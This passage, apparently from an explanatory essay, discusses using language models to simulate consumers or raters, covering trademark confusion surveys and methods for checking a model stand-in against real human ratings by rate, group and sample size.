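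Courts don't seem to have ruled on whether a simulated confusion survey is admissible, but their treatment of real surveys suggests it would face serious objections. In a dispute over the name Kudoboard, described in The TMCA's *faulty universe and suggestive stimuli doom admissibility of consumer survey evidence*, a court excluded a survey partly because the population it sampled left out relevant consumers. A simulated survey questions no consumers, so the expert would have to prove that the model's answers match theirs.

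INTA's *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Likelihood of Confusion Analysis* (2026), a report commissioned by an international association of trademark owners and lawyers, considers using AI to help trademark examiners decide whether two marks are too similar. It concludes that the process relies on context, perception and judgment that AI "cannot fully replicate".

Language models that simulate consumers may misreport confusion, which often comes from not knowing something or remembering it badly. A shopper may dimly recall a logo seen months ago, whereas a model has probably been trained on text about who owns the brand and which lawsuits the owner has brought. Telling the model to act as a shopper doesn't remove that information, so it may understate confusion. It could also overstate it if it has learned from legal writing that similar names confuse people. Buying intentions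 depend less on this kind of ignorance, so predicting them well doesn't show that a model can predict confusion.

### Checking a stand-in

A stand-in's ratings are evidence about a population only if someone has compared them with that population's answers to the same question about the same items. For example, a developer that wants a model to predict whether David Greene's listeners would recognise a cloned voice has to play some of the clips to those listeners.

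A model's predictions can correlate highly with people's objections and still misstate how often people object. If people object to three kinds of output at rates of 10%, 20% and 40%, and the model predicts 5%, 10% and 20%, the correlation is perfect but every predicted rate is half the actual rate. The evaluator therefore has to compare the rates themselves, as well as which outputs the people and the model flag and how widely opinions vary.

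The comparison has to cover each group the evaluation makes claims about, because a model can match the overall rate exactly while getting every group's rate wrong, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example.

Two other comparisons help interpret the result. One is how well two separate panels from the same group agree, since no stand-in can be expected to do much better than that. The other is a simple alternative, such as using the available raters' own reactions. For the abortion comments, raters' own reactions gave better estimates than their predictions did, so an evaluator who hadn't tried the simpler method would have added a question that made the estimates worse.

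Checking a stand-in against ratings from the group itself limits the savings. If 200 people from a group each rate one output and 15% object, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the check could easily miss a smaller error in the stand-in. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 1,200 people. The check is most worthwhile when the evaluator will use the same stand-in on many similar outputs and will collect new human ratings whenever the judge, the question or the kind of output changes. If the evaluator can't reach enough members of a group to run the check, they can still use a model's guesses about the group to help choose which outputs to show the few who are available.
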